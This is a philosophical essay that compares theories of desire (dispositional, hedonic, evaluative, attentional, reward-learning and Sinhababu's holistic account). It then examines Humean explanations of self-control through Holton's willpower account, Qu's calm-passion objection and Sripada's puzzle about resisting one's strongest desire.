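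Quinn concludes that this state gives Radioman no reason to turn on a radio, even when doing so has no downside. It may explain why he does it, but it does not "make the act sensible". Quinn was unsure whether to call the state a desire. Smithies and Weiss argue that it is not one. They claim that if someone desires a thing for its own sake, and not on the basis of other desires or beliefs, the desire gives her at least some reason to pursue it. Radioman has no reason to turn on radios, so they conclude that he doesn't desire to, and that being disposed to act is not enough for desire.

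Philosophers disagree about what Radioman lacks. Quinn says it is the thought that turning on a radio would lead to something good. Smith, in later work, says that Radioman would not like the world to be the way he is disposed to make it. Smithies and Weiss say he feels no attraction to the prospect of turning on a radio.

Pineda-Oliva denies that Radioman lacks anything. He thinks the case seems odd only because Radioman has no further purpose, and people often act without one, as when someone follows a bird's flight for the sake of it. To show this, he imagines a demon who gives a man a disposition to be in noisy places. When the man enters a quiet room, he turns on a radio, opens the windows to let in the traffic noise, or starts singing. Pineda-Oliva thinks we would readily say that this man wants noise. But someone who watches a bird usually finds it interesting or beautiful. And if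 the man gets nothing out of the noise and sees nothing good in it, his behaviour is nearly as puzzling as Radioman's.

Lauria and Deonna (2017), in the essay collection *The Nature of Desire*, describe another answer, from Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, who suggest that Radioman has only an urge. A desire may involve wider dispositions, such as a disposition to form long-term plans, and he lacks these. Adding the thought that it is good for radios to be on would not make his behaviour easier to understand, because that thought would itself be puzzling.

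A dispositionalist can also deny that desires always give people reasons. The Humean theory of motivation is about what moves people, and Davidson's man with a yen to drink paint is moved by that yen whether or not it gives him a reason to drink. Similarly, Quinn could be right that Radioman has no reason to turn on radios, and Radioman could still want to. This is the most direct reply, but it raises a problem for Humeans. If Radioman's state is a desire, then almost anything that produces intentional action will be one, and the theory again faces the charge of triviality. If his state is not a desire, he acts intentionally without one, and the theory is false of him. Sinhababu can accept the second option because he defends the theory only for human beings as they actually are, but it is not open to Humeans who think the theory is true of every possible agent.

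### Pleasure at the prospect

On a simple pleasure-based theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. Galen Strawson supports this approach in *Mental Reality* (1994) by imagining the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground who care a great deal about the local weather. They have thoughts and feelings but no ability or disposition to behave in any way. If the prospect of sunshine delights them and the prospect of rain upsets them, they seem to want sunshine, but a theory that identifies desires with dispositions to act implies that they want nothing.

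In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies argues that pleasure also explains how people know what they want. To find out whether you want another glass of wine, you can imagine having one and notice how you feel. You don't need to observe your own behaviour, as you would to find out what someone else wants.

Smithies changes Strawson's definition to deal with desires that disappear when people expect to satisfy them. Charlotte wants to watch a game of bossaball, but only while she is unsure whether she will get the chance. She loses interest as soon as she believes she will, so she is not disposed to feel pleased at that point. But she meets Smithies's condition for desiring something, which is to be disposed to feel pleasure in it when one imagines it, or displeasure when one imagines its absence.

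Daniel Friedrich, in a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection, objects to pleasure-based theories with an example from Mark Johnston. A man enjoys the thought of working in a soup kitchen because he likes to see himself in a good moral light, but actually working there does not appeal to him. Smithies distinguishes between enjoying the act of imagining something and enjoying what one imagines. The distinction fits someone who enjoys picturing the gruesome scenes in a horror film. It is harder to apply to Johnston's man, because part of what pleases him is the imagined scene, in which he is a good person.

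In another example, from Fred Feldman, a man does his duty for its own sake but gets no pleasure from doing it or thinking about it. If the thought of neglecting it doesn't upset him either, Smithies says, he has no desire to do his duty and acts only because he believes it is right. Smithies accepts that this means rejecting the Humean theory of motivation. A Humean who identifies desires with dispositions to act would say that the same man wants to do his duty.

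Experiments on rats suggest that motivation can change without a matching change in pleasure. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that rats given amphetamine, which raises levels of the brain chemical dopamine, ran faster towards sugary food but did not lick their lips more often when they ate it. Rats with depleted dopamine took little interest in food and could starve unless someone fed them, but they showed the usual signs of pleasure when given sugar. Berridge describes this as a difference between "wanting" and "liking". Smithies replies that the rats on amphetamine are like Radioman, because they are motivated to get the food without desiring it.

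This reply is consistent, but it is strange to say that a rat racing towards food does not want it. One could avoid this oddity by saying that people use "desire" for more than one kind of state. In *Pleasure and Desire*, a post about his 2025 book, Carruthers distinguishes desires that involve feeling from goal states, and thinks that many philosophers conflate them.

### Seeing something as good

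Evaluative theories say that to desire something is to see it as good in some way, though not necessarily morally good. This explains why a desire makes an action seem sensible to the agent. Warren Quinn's Radioman turns on any radio he sees is off, but he sees nothing good in doing so, which explains why his behaviour does not seem sensible even to him.

In one version, a desire is a belief that the thing is good, or, on Gregory's account, that there is a reason to pursue it. Shaw (2021), in *Desire and What It's Rational to Do*, gives a counterexample. Tom loves chocolate and wants a slice of cake because of its thick chocolate coating. A reliable scientist then alters him so that chocolate will cause him pain and give him no pleasure, and tells him so. Tom believes her and now thinks the coating counts against eating the cake, but when he looks at the cake, he still feels inclined to eat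 some. David Lewis raised a more technical problem by showing that standard decision theory would produce contradictions if a rational person's motivation to make something true always matched how far she believed it to be good. Defenders of the view have replied by formulating it differently.

Stampe and Graham Oddie account for Tom's case by comparing desire to perception. Two lines can look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length, and similarly the cake can look good to Tom although he believes it isn't. But rats seem to want to get away from cats, and it is doubtful that anything appears good or bad to a rat, as opposed to pleasant or frightening. Defenders could reply that pleasure and fear are simple ways of representing things as good or bad, but this would bring the evaluative theory much closer to the pleasure-based one.

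Something can also appear good to a person who doesn't desire it. Döring and Eker point out that someone may think it would have been good if Mozart had lived longer, but this is a wish about the past rather than a desire. Pineda-Oliva makes a similar point about the employee and her boss. After they have talked about the pay rise, it may still seem good to her that they did, but she no longer wants to have the conversation.

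### Attention

On Scanlon's account, when a person desires something, her attention turns insistently to considerations that seem to count in favour of it, even if she firmly believes that they are not good reasons. This describes temptation well. A man on a diet may keep noticing how fresh the bread smells, even though he has decided that this is no reason to eat it.

Scanlon offers attention to apparent reasons as one way of having a desire, not as a complete theory. To cover a sleeping person's desires, the account would have to refer to a disposition for her attention to turn to such reasons. It also seems to pick out too narrow a kind of attention. If Katie wants Ohio State to win a football game, she will notice people talking about the game and look for news of the score, but neither the talk nor the score gives her a reason to want her team to win. Shaw objects that a young child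 can want ice cream before she has the concept of a reason, so it is hard to see how her desire could consist in something seeming to her to be a reason.

### Learning from rewards

Timothy Schroeder bases his theory of desire more on neuroscience than on what people ordinarily mean by the word. *Three Faces of Desire* (Schroeder 2004) discusses desire's connections with motivation, pleasure and reward, and treats the one with reward as essential. Schroeder argues that the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system is the common cause of the effects people associate with desire. On his definition, an organism desires p if it uses representations of p to drive reward-based learning.

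Suppose a monkey presses a lever without expecting anything to happen, and a banana appears. The monkey's brain registers that things have gone better than expected, and this makes the monkey more likely to press the lever again. Once it has learned to expect the banana, getting one teaches it nothing, but pressing the lever and getting nothing weakens the habit. On Schroeder's view, the monkey wants bananas because representing that it has got one drives this kind of learning.

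Carolyn Morillo had drawn a different conclusion from similar evidence. She held that the release of dopamine is pleasure, and that desire is the same thing. Schroeder replies that the reward system is only one cause of pleasure. In support, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some drugs cause pleasure without acting through the reward system, and that rats deprived of the system can still enjoy tastes.

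Schroeder's theory explains well why the same desire can show itself more or less strongly. A father who wants his daughter Cecilia to be well may do less for her when he is sleepy. The thought of a dog biting her may horrify him more than the thought of her catching chickenpox, even if he thinks the two would be about equally bad for her. This doesn't mean he cares less about her when he is tired or when the danger is a disease. Schroeder can say that the learning a desire would drive determines its strength, while its effects on action and feeling vary. A theory that measures a desire only by the behaviour it produces has more trouble explaining how the desire could stay equally strong when those effects change.

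The usual objection is that Schroeder's theory allows a creature that can neither move nor feel to have desires. It might desire sunny days without enjoying them, minding clouds or being disposed to do anything about the weather. Schroeder can answer that desire is a natural kind, a category whose underlying nature scientists have to discover, as chemists did with water. Still, most of us would say that a man who neither sought sunny days nor cared whether they came did not want them, whatever his brain was learning. Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly later used the theory in *In Praise of Desire* (2014) to explain praise and blame in terms of what people want for its own sake.

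### Sinhababu's five aspects of desire

Each of these theories has trouble with creatures that have only one of desire's usual effects. On holistic theories, which don't single out one effect, a creature has a desire if it has enough of them. Sinhababu similarly describes five aspects of human desire and uses them together to explain what people do and feel.

How much a desire motivates a person depends on how strong it is and how likely she thinks she is to satisfy it by acting. Desire also causes pleasure when she comes to think she is more likely to get what she wants, and displeasure when she comes to think it less likely. The amount is roughly proportional to the strength of the desire and the size of the change in her estimate. Suppose a woman's desire for a job has a strength of 10 on an arbitrary scale, and a phone call raises her estimate of her chances from 0.5 to 0.8. Her pleasure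 should be about 10 × 0.3 = 3 on the same scale. Vividly imagining what she wants will also please her.

Desire also directs attention. A hungry man who walks into a kitchen notices the coconut cream pie on the table, not the grain of the wood or the hum of the refrigerator. On Sinhababu's account, the man only has to associate the pie with what he wants, whereas on Scanlon's he must see something as a reason.

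There are also two kinds of desire, positive desires and aversions. Someone with a positive desire, such as a desire for a delicious meal, feels delight when she finds she can satisfy it and disappointment when she finds she can't. Someone with an aversion, such as an aversion to missing a flight, feels relief when she finds she can avoid what she is averse to and anxiety when she finds she might not.

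Finally, vivid images intensify desires. Sinhababu takes this from Hume, who tells a story about ancient Athens. Themistocles had a secret plan to burn the ships of the other Greeks, which would have given Athens control of the sea. He explained it only to Aristides, who told the Athenians that it would be very advantageous but terribly unjust, and they voted unanimously against it. Hume thought they rejected it because they had heard that the plan was advantageous but not how, which made the advantage hard to picture, and not because they had an unusual love of justice. If they had been able to imagine their fleet ruling the sea, they might have voted differently. According to Sinhababu, a vivid image greatly strengthens the feelings a desire causes and substantially increases its power to motivate.

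To test the Humean theory, researchers need evidence of a desire besides the action it is supposed to explain. Every aspect of desire except motivation can provide such evidence. Researchers could estimate how much people want something from how pleased they are by good news about it, or record where they look. They could also check whether people who seem to act from an aversion feel relief, not delight, when they succeed. A vivid picture of a beach should make people keener to go there if they already like beaches, but not if they have no desire that a beach would satisfy.

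The prediction about vivid images is the easiest of these to excuse when it fails. Sinhababu limits it to the images' immediate effects, because an image can also change what people believe or strengthen an opposing desire. Someone who sees another person fall ill after eating a strange fruit will be less inclined to try it, however vivid the sight of the fruit. An experimenter would therefore have to check for such effects before counting a failed prediction against the theory.

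Feldman's dutiful man would be a better test. If researchers found people who reliably did their duty but felt nothing when they succeeded or failed, and paid no special attention to opportunities to do it, Sinhababu could not easily say that a desire moved them. On a theory where desire requires only a disposition to act, they would still count as having a desire.

For each theory, the table lists what a creature must have to desire anything and whether Radioman wants to turn on radios.

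| Theory of desire | What a creature must have | Does Radioman want to turn on radios? |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition to act | Behaviour only: a disposition to do what would bring something about if its beliefs were true | Yes |
| Pleasure | Feeling: a disposition to feel pleasure or displeasure at a prospect | No |
| Seeing as good | Evaluation: a belief or appearance that something is good | No |
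| Directed attention | Attention that keeps turning to apparent reasons | No, because he sees nothing in favour of it |
| Reward learning | Learning driven by representations of what it desires | Only if a radio's being on drives such learning in him |

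## Is effortful self-control the work of a calm passion?

In *Hume's (Ad Hoc?) Appeal to the Calm Passions*, Qu describes a student who reluctantly stays at home to revise for tomorrow's test instead of going to a party with her friends. It seems to her that she wanted to go to the party and had no desire to revise, and that she revised only because she could see it was sensible. Qu uses this as an apparent counterexample to Hume, because the only desire the student noticed was the one she didn't act on.

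Hume would reply that she did want something revising would get her, such as a good mark, but that this desire caused so little feeling that she mistook it for reason. This may explain why she noticed no desire to revise. But she probably noticed that it took effort to stay at her desk. If a calm passion kept her there, and calm passions cause hardly any feeling, it is not obvious why staying was a struggle.

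### Calm is not the same as weak

Hume thinks people naturally mistake some desires for reason because they judge by how things feel. Reasoning rarely causes any emotion. Someone who adds up a bill, for example, usually feels neither pleasure nor uneasiness. Some desires cause just as little disturbance. Hume mentions instincts such as benevolence, resentment, love of life and kindness to children, and also a general desire for what is good. In *Hume's Theory of Motivation*, the philosopher Daniel Shaw describes a parent who puts money aside for the children's education while planning the family budget. The parent is aware only of thoughts about how much university will cost, but on Hume's view, a calm kindness to the children also motivates the saving.

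The same passion can be calm at one time and violent at another. Resentment is on Hume's list of calm passions, but he says that when someone injures him he often feels a violent resentment and wants the person punished, regardless of any benefit to himself.

Hume argues in *Of the causes of the violent passions* that a violent passion need not be a strong one, because how much a passion disturbs someone is a poor guide to how much it influences what she does. Once a passion has become "a settled principle of action", it no longer meets any resistance, so it governs her conduct without agitating her. A man who has saved money all his life may feel nothing when he makes his monthly deposit. He may also be furious for a moment with another driver and do nothing about it. His desire to save is calm and strong, while his anger is violent and weak. The same good also causes a violent passion when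 it is near and a calm one when it is remote. A student may therefore feel a violent desire to go to a party tonight and only a calm desire for a good mark that she won't receive for weeks.

Hume calls it "strength of mind" when calm passions prevail over violent ones, and he thinks nobody has this virtue all the time. He advises anyone who wants to push a man into acting to work on the man's violent passions. Hume sums up his discussion of the will in *The same subject continu'd* by saying that violent passions generally have more influence, but that calm ones can control them when "corroborated by reflection, and seconded by resolution". He doesn't explain there what a resolution is or how it helps. So saying that the student has strength of mind describes how her evening turned out but doesn't explain how she managed it. The philosopher John Wright observes that Hume's moral theory tends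 to play down conflicts of this kind.

### Did Hume invent calm passions to save his theory?

Critics worry that if a Humean can assume an unnoticed desire whenever someone reports none, no report could count against the theory. Barry Stroud and Rachel Cohon think Hume gives too little evidence for calm passions. Stroud proposes defining a desire by its role in producing action, so a person can have one without feeling it. Qu objects that this makes the theory as empty as the claim that egg-breakers break eggs.

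Commentators also disagree about whether Hume thinks people feel calm passions at all. Shaw, in the second part of *Hume's Theory of Motivation*, says that if calm passions are very faint or imperceptible feelings, Hume has only "a lame argument", because nothing independent shows that such feelings are always present. Qu replies that Hume describes calm passions as producing little emotion rather than none. Hume also thinks that a belief has a feeling of its own, and that people confuse calm passions with reason because the two feel alike. A careful enough observer could therefore tell them apart.

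Hume's essay on taste contains a story that fits this suggestion. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a barrel, and one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. They are laughed at, but both are proved right when the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather strap is found at the bottom. In the student's case, there is no such independent evidence. If one student reports a faint desire to revise and another reports only a belief that she should, more careful introspection may not settle which of them is right.

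Qu accepts that many people would report a belief, and defends Hume on grounds of simplicity instead. Let M mean "sets the end of an action", P "is a passion" and R "is reason". Then the two theories are:

- Hume: ∀x (Mx → Px)
- The rationalist: ∀x (Mx → (Px ∨ Rx))

Humeans and rationalists agree that passions such as hunger set ends, so the rationalist must posit everything Hume does, plus a faculty of practical reason. (As written, the rationalist formula follows from Hume's, so a rationalist must add that reason sometimes sets an end.) Qu concludes that Hume may reasonably explain away a few awkward cases.

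This is a good reason to look for a hidden desire, but it does not show that the student has one. Her other feelings would be better evidence. If she becomes anxious when she learns that the test covers a chapter she hasn't read, and is relieved when the teacher cancels the test, she probably did care about the result, even though she noticed no such desire while revising.

### Holton's smoker

The effort of self-control is harder for a Humean to explain than the absence of a felt desire. Richard Holton, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, approaches this effort through resolutions. Suppose a woman wants to work this evening but knows that, when evening comes, she will want to do something else more. She can resolve now to work, forming an intention meant to hold out against the desires she expects to have.

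For Holton, people are weak-willed when they unreasonably abandon a resolution because of the very desires it was meant to defeat. A man who believes he should give up meat, but admits he has never intended to, is akratic because he acts against his own judgement, but he isn't weak-willed. He would be if he kept resolving to give up meat and kept giving in to rare steaks. Strength of will is the ability to keep a resolution when it is reasonable to keep it. Someone who resolves on a whim to go two days without water, and persists despite a terrible thirst, is stubborn rather than strong-willed.

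Holton's main example is a smoker who has four options to compare:

- A: I give up smoking for good soon.
- B: I don't give up smoking for good soon.
- C: I don't resist this cigarette.
- D: I resist this cigarette.

Suppose a smoker prefers quitting to continuing to smoke. Just before each cigarette, she also prefers smoking it to refusing it, because one cigarette does little harm and gives her a lot of pleasure. She can smoke this one and still quit soon, so her desire to quit gives her no reason to refuse it. The same is true of the next one. If she always acts on her strongest desire, it seems that she will never quit, even if she wants to quit more than she wants any particular cigarette.

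A Humean can add another desire to the explanation. Suppose the smoker resolves to stop on Monday and has a strong desire to keep her resolutions. From Monday, she can't both keep her resolution and smoke the next cigarette. If her desire to keep her resolutions is stronger than her desire to smoke, she won't smoke it. Monday matters because she chose it, though she could have picked any other day.

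Alternatively, a Humean can add two beliefs:

- Effective: If I resist this cigarette, I will stop smoking for good.
- Necessary: If I smoke this cigarette, I will not stop smoking for good.

Without the first belief, she would see no point in resisting, and without the second, she could smoke this cigarette and still expect to give up. If she holds both, her desire to give up counts against smoking this one.

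Holton doubts that a reasonable smoker would believe either. Refusing the first cigarette is easy compared with refusing for weeks, and many people give up only after several attempts. But a Humean doesn't need her to be certain. On Sinhababu's rule, the force towards an action is the strength of a desire times the amount by which the action seems to raise the chance of satisfying it. Suppose her desire to give up has a strength of 20, and her desire for the pleasure of this cigarette a strength of 8. If she thinks resisting makes no difference to her chances of giving up, the force towards resisting is 20 × 0 = 0, and she smokes. If she thinks it raises her chances from 0.2 to 0.7, the force is 20 × 0.5 = 10. This is more than the force of 8 × 1 = 8 towards smoking, so she refuses. She can believe that resisting improves her chances this much while knowing that other people needed several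 attempts.

On both proposals, the smoker refuses because a stronger desire defeats a weaker one. Holton's main objection is that refusing usually feels instead like a struggle, in which she keeps her resolution by making an effort. He adds that when people hold back their emotions or control their thoughts, their pulse and blood pressure rise, as they do in other kinds of effort.

### Three accounts of how people keep resolutions

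Holton compares the Humean account with two alternatives. The "augmented Humean" account follows Bratman in treating intentions as a separate kind of state that can also motivate. Holton's own account adds a faculty of willpower.

| Account | What motivates a person | What decides whether she keeps a resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Humean | Desires | Whether her desires in favour of keeping it are stronger than those against |
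| Augmented Humean | Desires and intentions | Whether the resolution is stronger than the contrary desires |
| Willpower | Desires and intentions | The strength of both, and also how strong her willpower is and whether she uses it |

The augmented account already conflicts with the Humean theory, because it allows an intention to move someone after the desire behind it has gone. Humeans who follow Sinhababu in analysing intentions as combinations of desires and beliefs will therefore reject it. Holton thinks the account doesn't go far enough. Keeping a resolution feels to him like actively doing something, not like letting the stronger of two desires, or of an intention and a desire, move him.

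Holton also argues from the circumstances in which people break their resolutions. Former alcoholics are far more likely to drink again when tired, anxious or depressed, and these states make people more likely to break resolutions of every kind, from eating well to not watching daytime television. Holton finds it simpler to suppose that tiredness weakens a single ability on which all these resolutions depend than that it strengthens every temptation or weakens every resolution at once. In his later book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, he argues that resisting temptation uses up willpower much as resisting a physical force uses up a muscle's energy. This part of his case relies on experiments that psychologists have since disputed.

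### Refusing to reconsider

Holton thinks willpower is the effort of refusing to reconsider a resolution. This effort can't be muscular, since it takes effort to keep a resolution not to smoke as well as one to start exercising.

Reconsidering a resolution, in Holton's sense, means suspending it and treating the matter as open. This need not end in a change of mind, but under strong temptation it usually does. Holton compares it to unbolting a sluice gate just to feel the force of the water, which nobody can then hold back.

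Someone might try to avoid this danger by not thinking about the resolution at all. This works for a man who has made himself get up at six to run so often that he now does it automatically, but he no longer needs willpower. It would not work for the smoker, because she lights cigarettes automatically. To stop herself, she has to notice when she has picked one up, which means thinking about smoking.

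She therefore needs to do what Holton calls rehearsal. She reminds herself of the resolution, and perhaps of her reasons for it, without treating it as open to revision. Rehearsal differs from reconsideration in degree, and can easily turn into it. Even thinking about the benefits of holding out can lead her to reconsider, because those benefits may look smaller to her while she is tempted.

Holton suggests that the smoker can keep her resolution without suppressing her thoughts. Suppressing a thought is hard, because if you try not to think of the number two, you will think of it. But it is easy not to work out the product of two large numbers, because that takes many steps and you can stop after the first. Arguing oneself out of a resolution, he thinks, is similar. The smoker can't prevent the thought of a cigarette from occurring to her, but she can refuse to go through the steps that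 would lead her to smoke it. Holton finds the same idea in Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, who counted it a sin to dwell on an evil thought but not to have one.

This is a believable description of how people resist temptation, but it is not very different from what Humeans say. Sinhababu (2018) argues in *Reply to Symposiasts* that people exercise willpower by turning their attention away from a temptation and towards a long-term goal. Since vivid images strengthen desires, this calms the desire for the temptation and makes the desire for the goal more violent. On both accounts, the smoker keeps her resolution by controlling what she thinks about.

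They disagree about what moves her to do this. Holton says that an intention can move someone directly, without any desire to carry it out. A desire to be resolute may help if keeping the resolution takes a lot of effort, but if her willpower is strong, even a weak desire may be enough. He compares willpower to physical fitness, because predicting how fast someone will run a mile requires knowing the state of their body as well as their beliefs and desires.

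A Humean can accept this comparison. A runner's legs affect how fast she goes, but they don't give her a motive to run. Likewise, the ability to control one's attention may vary between people and weaken with tiredness without being a motive. The Humean theory is false only if someone uses this ability without wanting anything that using it would achieve. A further puzzle is why she would use it while the temptation is her strongest desire. Holton also admits in a footnote that his experimental evidence for a faculty of willpower does not show that the faculty works by blocking reconsideration.

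### How a conflict between desires might feel

Hume had part of an answer to the problem of effort. He says that when two passions oppose each other, they commonly produce a new emotion and more disorder than two equally forceful passions that agree. A conflict can therefore cause agitation even when one of the passions in it is calm. The student's desire for a good mark might cause almost no feeling on a free evening, but considerable agitation when it keeps her from a party.

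The rest of Hume's account fits Qu's student less well. He thinks the new emotion turns into whichever passion is predominant and makes it more violent. If her desire for a good mark is predominant, the conflict should make her feel eager to revise. Some people do become more determined when something stands in their way, but she feels no eagerness at all. Hume explains why she is agitated, but he seems to be wrong about how she would experience it.

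Sinhababu offers a fuller explanation, using the example of a teacher who has promised to return his students' papers tomorrow. As he sits down to grade them, friends invite him to a party. He stays, and says he is doing what he has to do, not what he wants to do. Sinhababu thinks the teacher has a positive desire to go to the party and an aversion to breaking his promise. If he seriously considers both options, he feels excited about the party and dreads facing the students without their papers. If he no longer had to grade them, he would feel relief rather than delight. This difference in feeling makes it natural to describe the grading as something he has to do.

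A more reliable teacher might never consider breaking the promise. He would feel some disappointment about the party, but his weaker feeling about the promise would determine what he did. In Sinhababu's view, this feeling is weak because breaking a promise is an abstract idea and the teacher thinks he is unlikely to do it, so he never pictures it vividly. Sinhababu compares this with an offer to pay his own family $100 if he jumps out of a fourth-storey window. He would refuse without any strong emotion, although few of his desires are stronger than his desire to stay alive. If a billionaire offered to give $100 million to Doctors Without Borders for the same jump, he would have to consider it seriously. He would then imagine the fall, and his fear of death would become violent. His desire to stay alive is a convincing example of a desire that can be strong while it is calm.

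Vividness also explains why temptation is worst when its object is close. A smoker can picture enjoying a cigarette from an open packet more easily than she can picture enjoying better health in ten years. The packet therefore makes her desire to smoke feel more intense and motivate her more strongly. If her desire for health is still stronger, she will refuse the cigarette even though her desire to smoke feels more intense.

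But effort is different from anxiety and excitement. A Humean might point out that the stronger team in a tug-of-war also has to strain. Holton could answer that the smoker feels as if she is pulling on one side, whereas if her desires alone settle the matter, she seems more like the rope. He complains that some accounts of action seem to make the agent a mere spectator.

Sinhababu's explanation of akrasia suggests a reply. In his example, he is watching a repeat of *Buffy the Vampire Slayer* at two in the morning, and he watches for another hour despite telling himself to go to bed because he wants to attend a workshop the next day. He thinks that the vivid images on the screen greatly increase the power of one desire to move him, but do less to increase its control over his attention when he judges what he ought to do. His calmer desire to attend the workshop still guides that judgement.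 If this is right, people will tend to side with the calm desire and experience the violent one as something acting on them. Directing attention is also an action, and it can be hard work, for example when reading beside a television. Together these points may explain the feeling of effort, though Sinhababu's evidence is his own experience of such cases.

### Choosing from a menu

Holton grants that a conflict between desires can feel like a struggle. A diner who has made no resolution may find it hard to choose from a long and attractive menu. But he says the effort of choosing feels different from the effort of keeping a resolution, and he thinks the two should feel the same if the Humean account is right. The regrets differ too. The diner may wish she had ordered the risotto, while someone who abandons a resolution may feel guilt or shame.

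This doesn't follow, because conflicts between desires can feel different when the desires themselves feel different. The diner has several positive desires and has to leave most of them unsatisfied. The smoker has an aversion to breaking her resolution, and she acts against it if she smokes. Fear and hunger also feel quite different, but nobody concludes that one of them is not a motive.

A fairer comparison would involve an aversion but no resolution. Suppose a woman is carrying a dish from the oven and finds it painfully hot. She badly wants to let go, but she doesn't want the dinner on the floor, so she holds on until she reaches the table. Holding on takes effort, but she plainly does it because she wants to save the dinner. So an action can feel like an effort against desire even when a desire motivates it.

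Holton could say that she too is refusing to reconsider her intention to reach the table. He discusses some evidence that ordinary choices tire people in the same way as keeping resolutions does. He doubts it, but says that if it is right, perhaps every decision involves a refusal to reconsider. He admits that he could then no longer object that the Humean account makes willpower too much like choice. He would still reject the account, but the contrast with the menu would not help him.

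### How much can a feeling of effort show?

People feel something when they resist temptation, and the Humean theory is compatible with this because it does not specify how it should feel when a stronger desire prevails. Resisting may feel easy if habit has removed all opposition, and hard if the opposing desire is vivid. The same feeling of effort could also arise if the person were holding to an intention against a desire, or using a special faculty. To argue for one of these explanations over the others, Holton has to rely on evidence about when people succeed or fail at resisting temptation.

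Humeans can't dismiss feelings altogether, since Sinhababu treats anxiety and relief as evidence of an aversion. But we can find out, without asking the teacher what is moving him, whether his anxiety disappears when his students no longer need the papers. The student's impression that no desire moved her is instead a judgement about the cause of her own action, and people can be wrong about such causes.

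The point at which people stop making an effort can be evidence in the same way. Holton describes people squeezing a handgrip for as long as they can. He suspects that most let go before their muscles fail, and that they would hold on for a few more seconds for a large sum of money. Similarly, a man who has resolved not to drink wine with dinner may know that he could resist, and drink it anyway because he finds it so appealing. A Humean would expect both if effort is unpleasant and people put up with it only when they want the result enough.

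A better test would be a resolution that no desire supports any longer. Suppose a man gave up sugar to please his wife, but they have since divorced and he no longer cares about pleasing her. He isn't worried about his health, it wouldn't bother him to break a resolution, and refusing sweet things never became a habit. Someone offers him cake that he would enjoy. On Holton's account, the old resolution could by itself move him to struggle and refuse. A Humean would expect him to eat the cake. If many people in his position made an effort to refuse, that would be strong evidence against the Humean theory. But people who struggle to keep a resolution usually mind failing a great deal. The shame that Holton mentions is a sign that they wanted to succeed.

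## How can anyone resist the desire that is strongest at the time?

Sally is on a diet. At dinner, a waiter puts a chocolate cake on the table, and at that moment she wants a slice more than anything else. She makes an effort and refuses it. *How is Willpower Possible?* (Sripada, 2012) uses a similar case, with key lime pie, to introduce a puzzle. If Sally most wants to eat the cake, it is hard to see what could move her to resist. If she wants even more to keep to her diet, she will refuse the cake anyway, and she seems not to need willpower.

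The puzzle consists of three claims that are plausible separately but can't all be true:

- Strength: Whenever people do something intentionally, they want to do it more than anything else they think they can do at the time.
- Action: Resisting a desire is something people do intentionally.
- Resistance: People sometimes resist the very desire that is strongest at the time.

If Action is true, Sally resists intentionally. Strength then implies that she wants to resist more than she wants to eat, so her desire to eat is not her strongest. The same reasoning applies to anyone else, so Resistance is false.

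The Humean theory of motivation says that a desire motivates every action. It does not say that people always act on their strongest desire, so it does not include Strength. But Humeans usually add something like Strength, as Sinhababu does with his rule that people initiate whatever they are most motivated to do. A solution to the puzzle might therefore leave the theory intact, or keep a desire behind every action but change the rule about strength. It might also allow something other than desire to motivate Sally, in which case the theory fails.

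### Tying oneself to the mast

Odysseus had himself tied to the mast before he sailed past the Sirens, because he knew that their song would make him want to steer towards them, which would kill him. When he gave the order, his strongest desire was to survive, and he acted on it. Mele (2013), in *Self-control, motivational strength, and exposure therapy*, gives a more ordinary example. A worker expects to be tempted to join his friends at the pub on Friday, so on Wednesday he emails them that he will be working late. They would make fun of him if he turned up, which gives him another motive to stay at work. Sally could similarly ask her friends to choose a restaurant that serves no desserts.

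Philosophers call taking precautions against a later desire diachronic self-control, and resisting a desire while one has it synchronic self-control. Only the synchronic kind is puzzling. In *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, on the Brains Blog, Nora Heinzelmann describes a model in which people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. In the afternoon, a diner may prefer a good night's sleep to a heavy dessert, but by dinnertime her preference may have reversed. The model explains why she might take precautions in the afternoon. It cannot describe someone who refuses the dessert while still preferring it, because it assumes people choose what they prefer.

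### A thought that comes unbidden

Michael Smith and the philosopher Jeanette Kennett keep Strength and give up Action. In *Frog and Toad Lose Control* (1996), they discuss a children's story in which a frog and a toad can't stop eating cookies. On their account, Sally cares more about her health than about immediate pleasure, but the sight and smell of the cake make the pleasure so vivid that she wants to eat it more than she wants to refuse. Then the cake strikes her as a lump of fat, and she imagines it curdling in her stomach. Her desire for health now has its full effect on this choice, and she wants to refuse more than she wants to eat.

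This thought occurred to Sally because she tends to have such thoughts at such times, perhaps because she trained herself to. She didn't call it up in order to resist. Kennett and Smith go on to argue, in *Synchronic Self-Control is Always Non-Actional* (1997), that all self-control in the moment is like this. While Sally wants the cake most, she has no other desire strong enough to make her do anything to resist it.

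This leaves the Humean theory intact, but it does not fit the experience of resisting. Sripada points out that people urge themselves to push a temptation out of their minds, and this feels like doing something. He also cites studies in which people in a brain scanner saw disturbing pictures. Before each picture, they got a cue either to dampen their reaction or simply to look, and they could do either on demand. Dampening a feeling can therefore be an action. But these people presumably wanted to follow the instructions more than they wanted to go on feeling disgusted, so the studies don't show that anyone can act in this way against their strongest desire. Kennett later accepted that self-control in the moment can be an action.

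### Giving oneself an order

Mele rejects Strength because people often do several things at once. Ann most wants to pedal her exercise bike while reading an email and listening to the radio. She does all three intentionally, but she can't want each of them more than the other two. Mele replaces Strength with the claim that whenever people act intentionally, they do, or try to do, what they are most motivated to do. On this view, they can also act on a weaker motive at the same time.

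In Mele's main example, Ian is watching golf on television when he thinks he should be painting his shed. He orders himself to get up, and he does. As Sally reaches for the cake, she could likewise order herself to leave it alone. Her desire to eat the cake competes with her desire not to eat it, since she can't satisfy both. But her desire to give the order competes only with any desire she has not to give it, which may be weak.

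It is not obvious why her motivation to keep quiet would be weak, since the order might stop her from eating the cake. Suppose her desire for the cake has a strength of 10, her desire to keep to her diet has a strength of 7, and she thinks the order has an even chance of working. On Sinhababu's rule, the force towards giving the order is 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 and the force towards keeping quiet is 10 × 0.5 = 5, so she keeps quiet and eats the cake.

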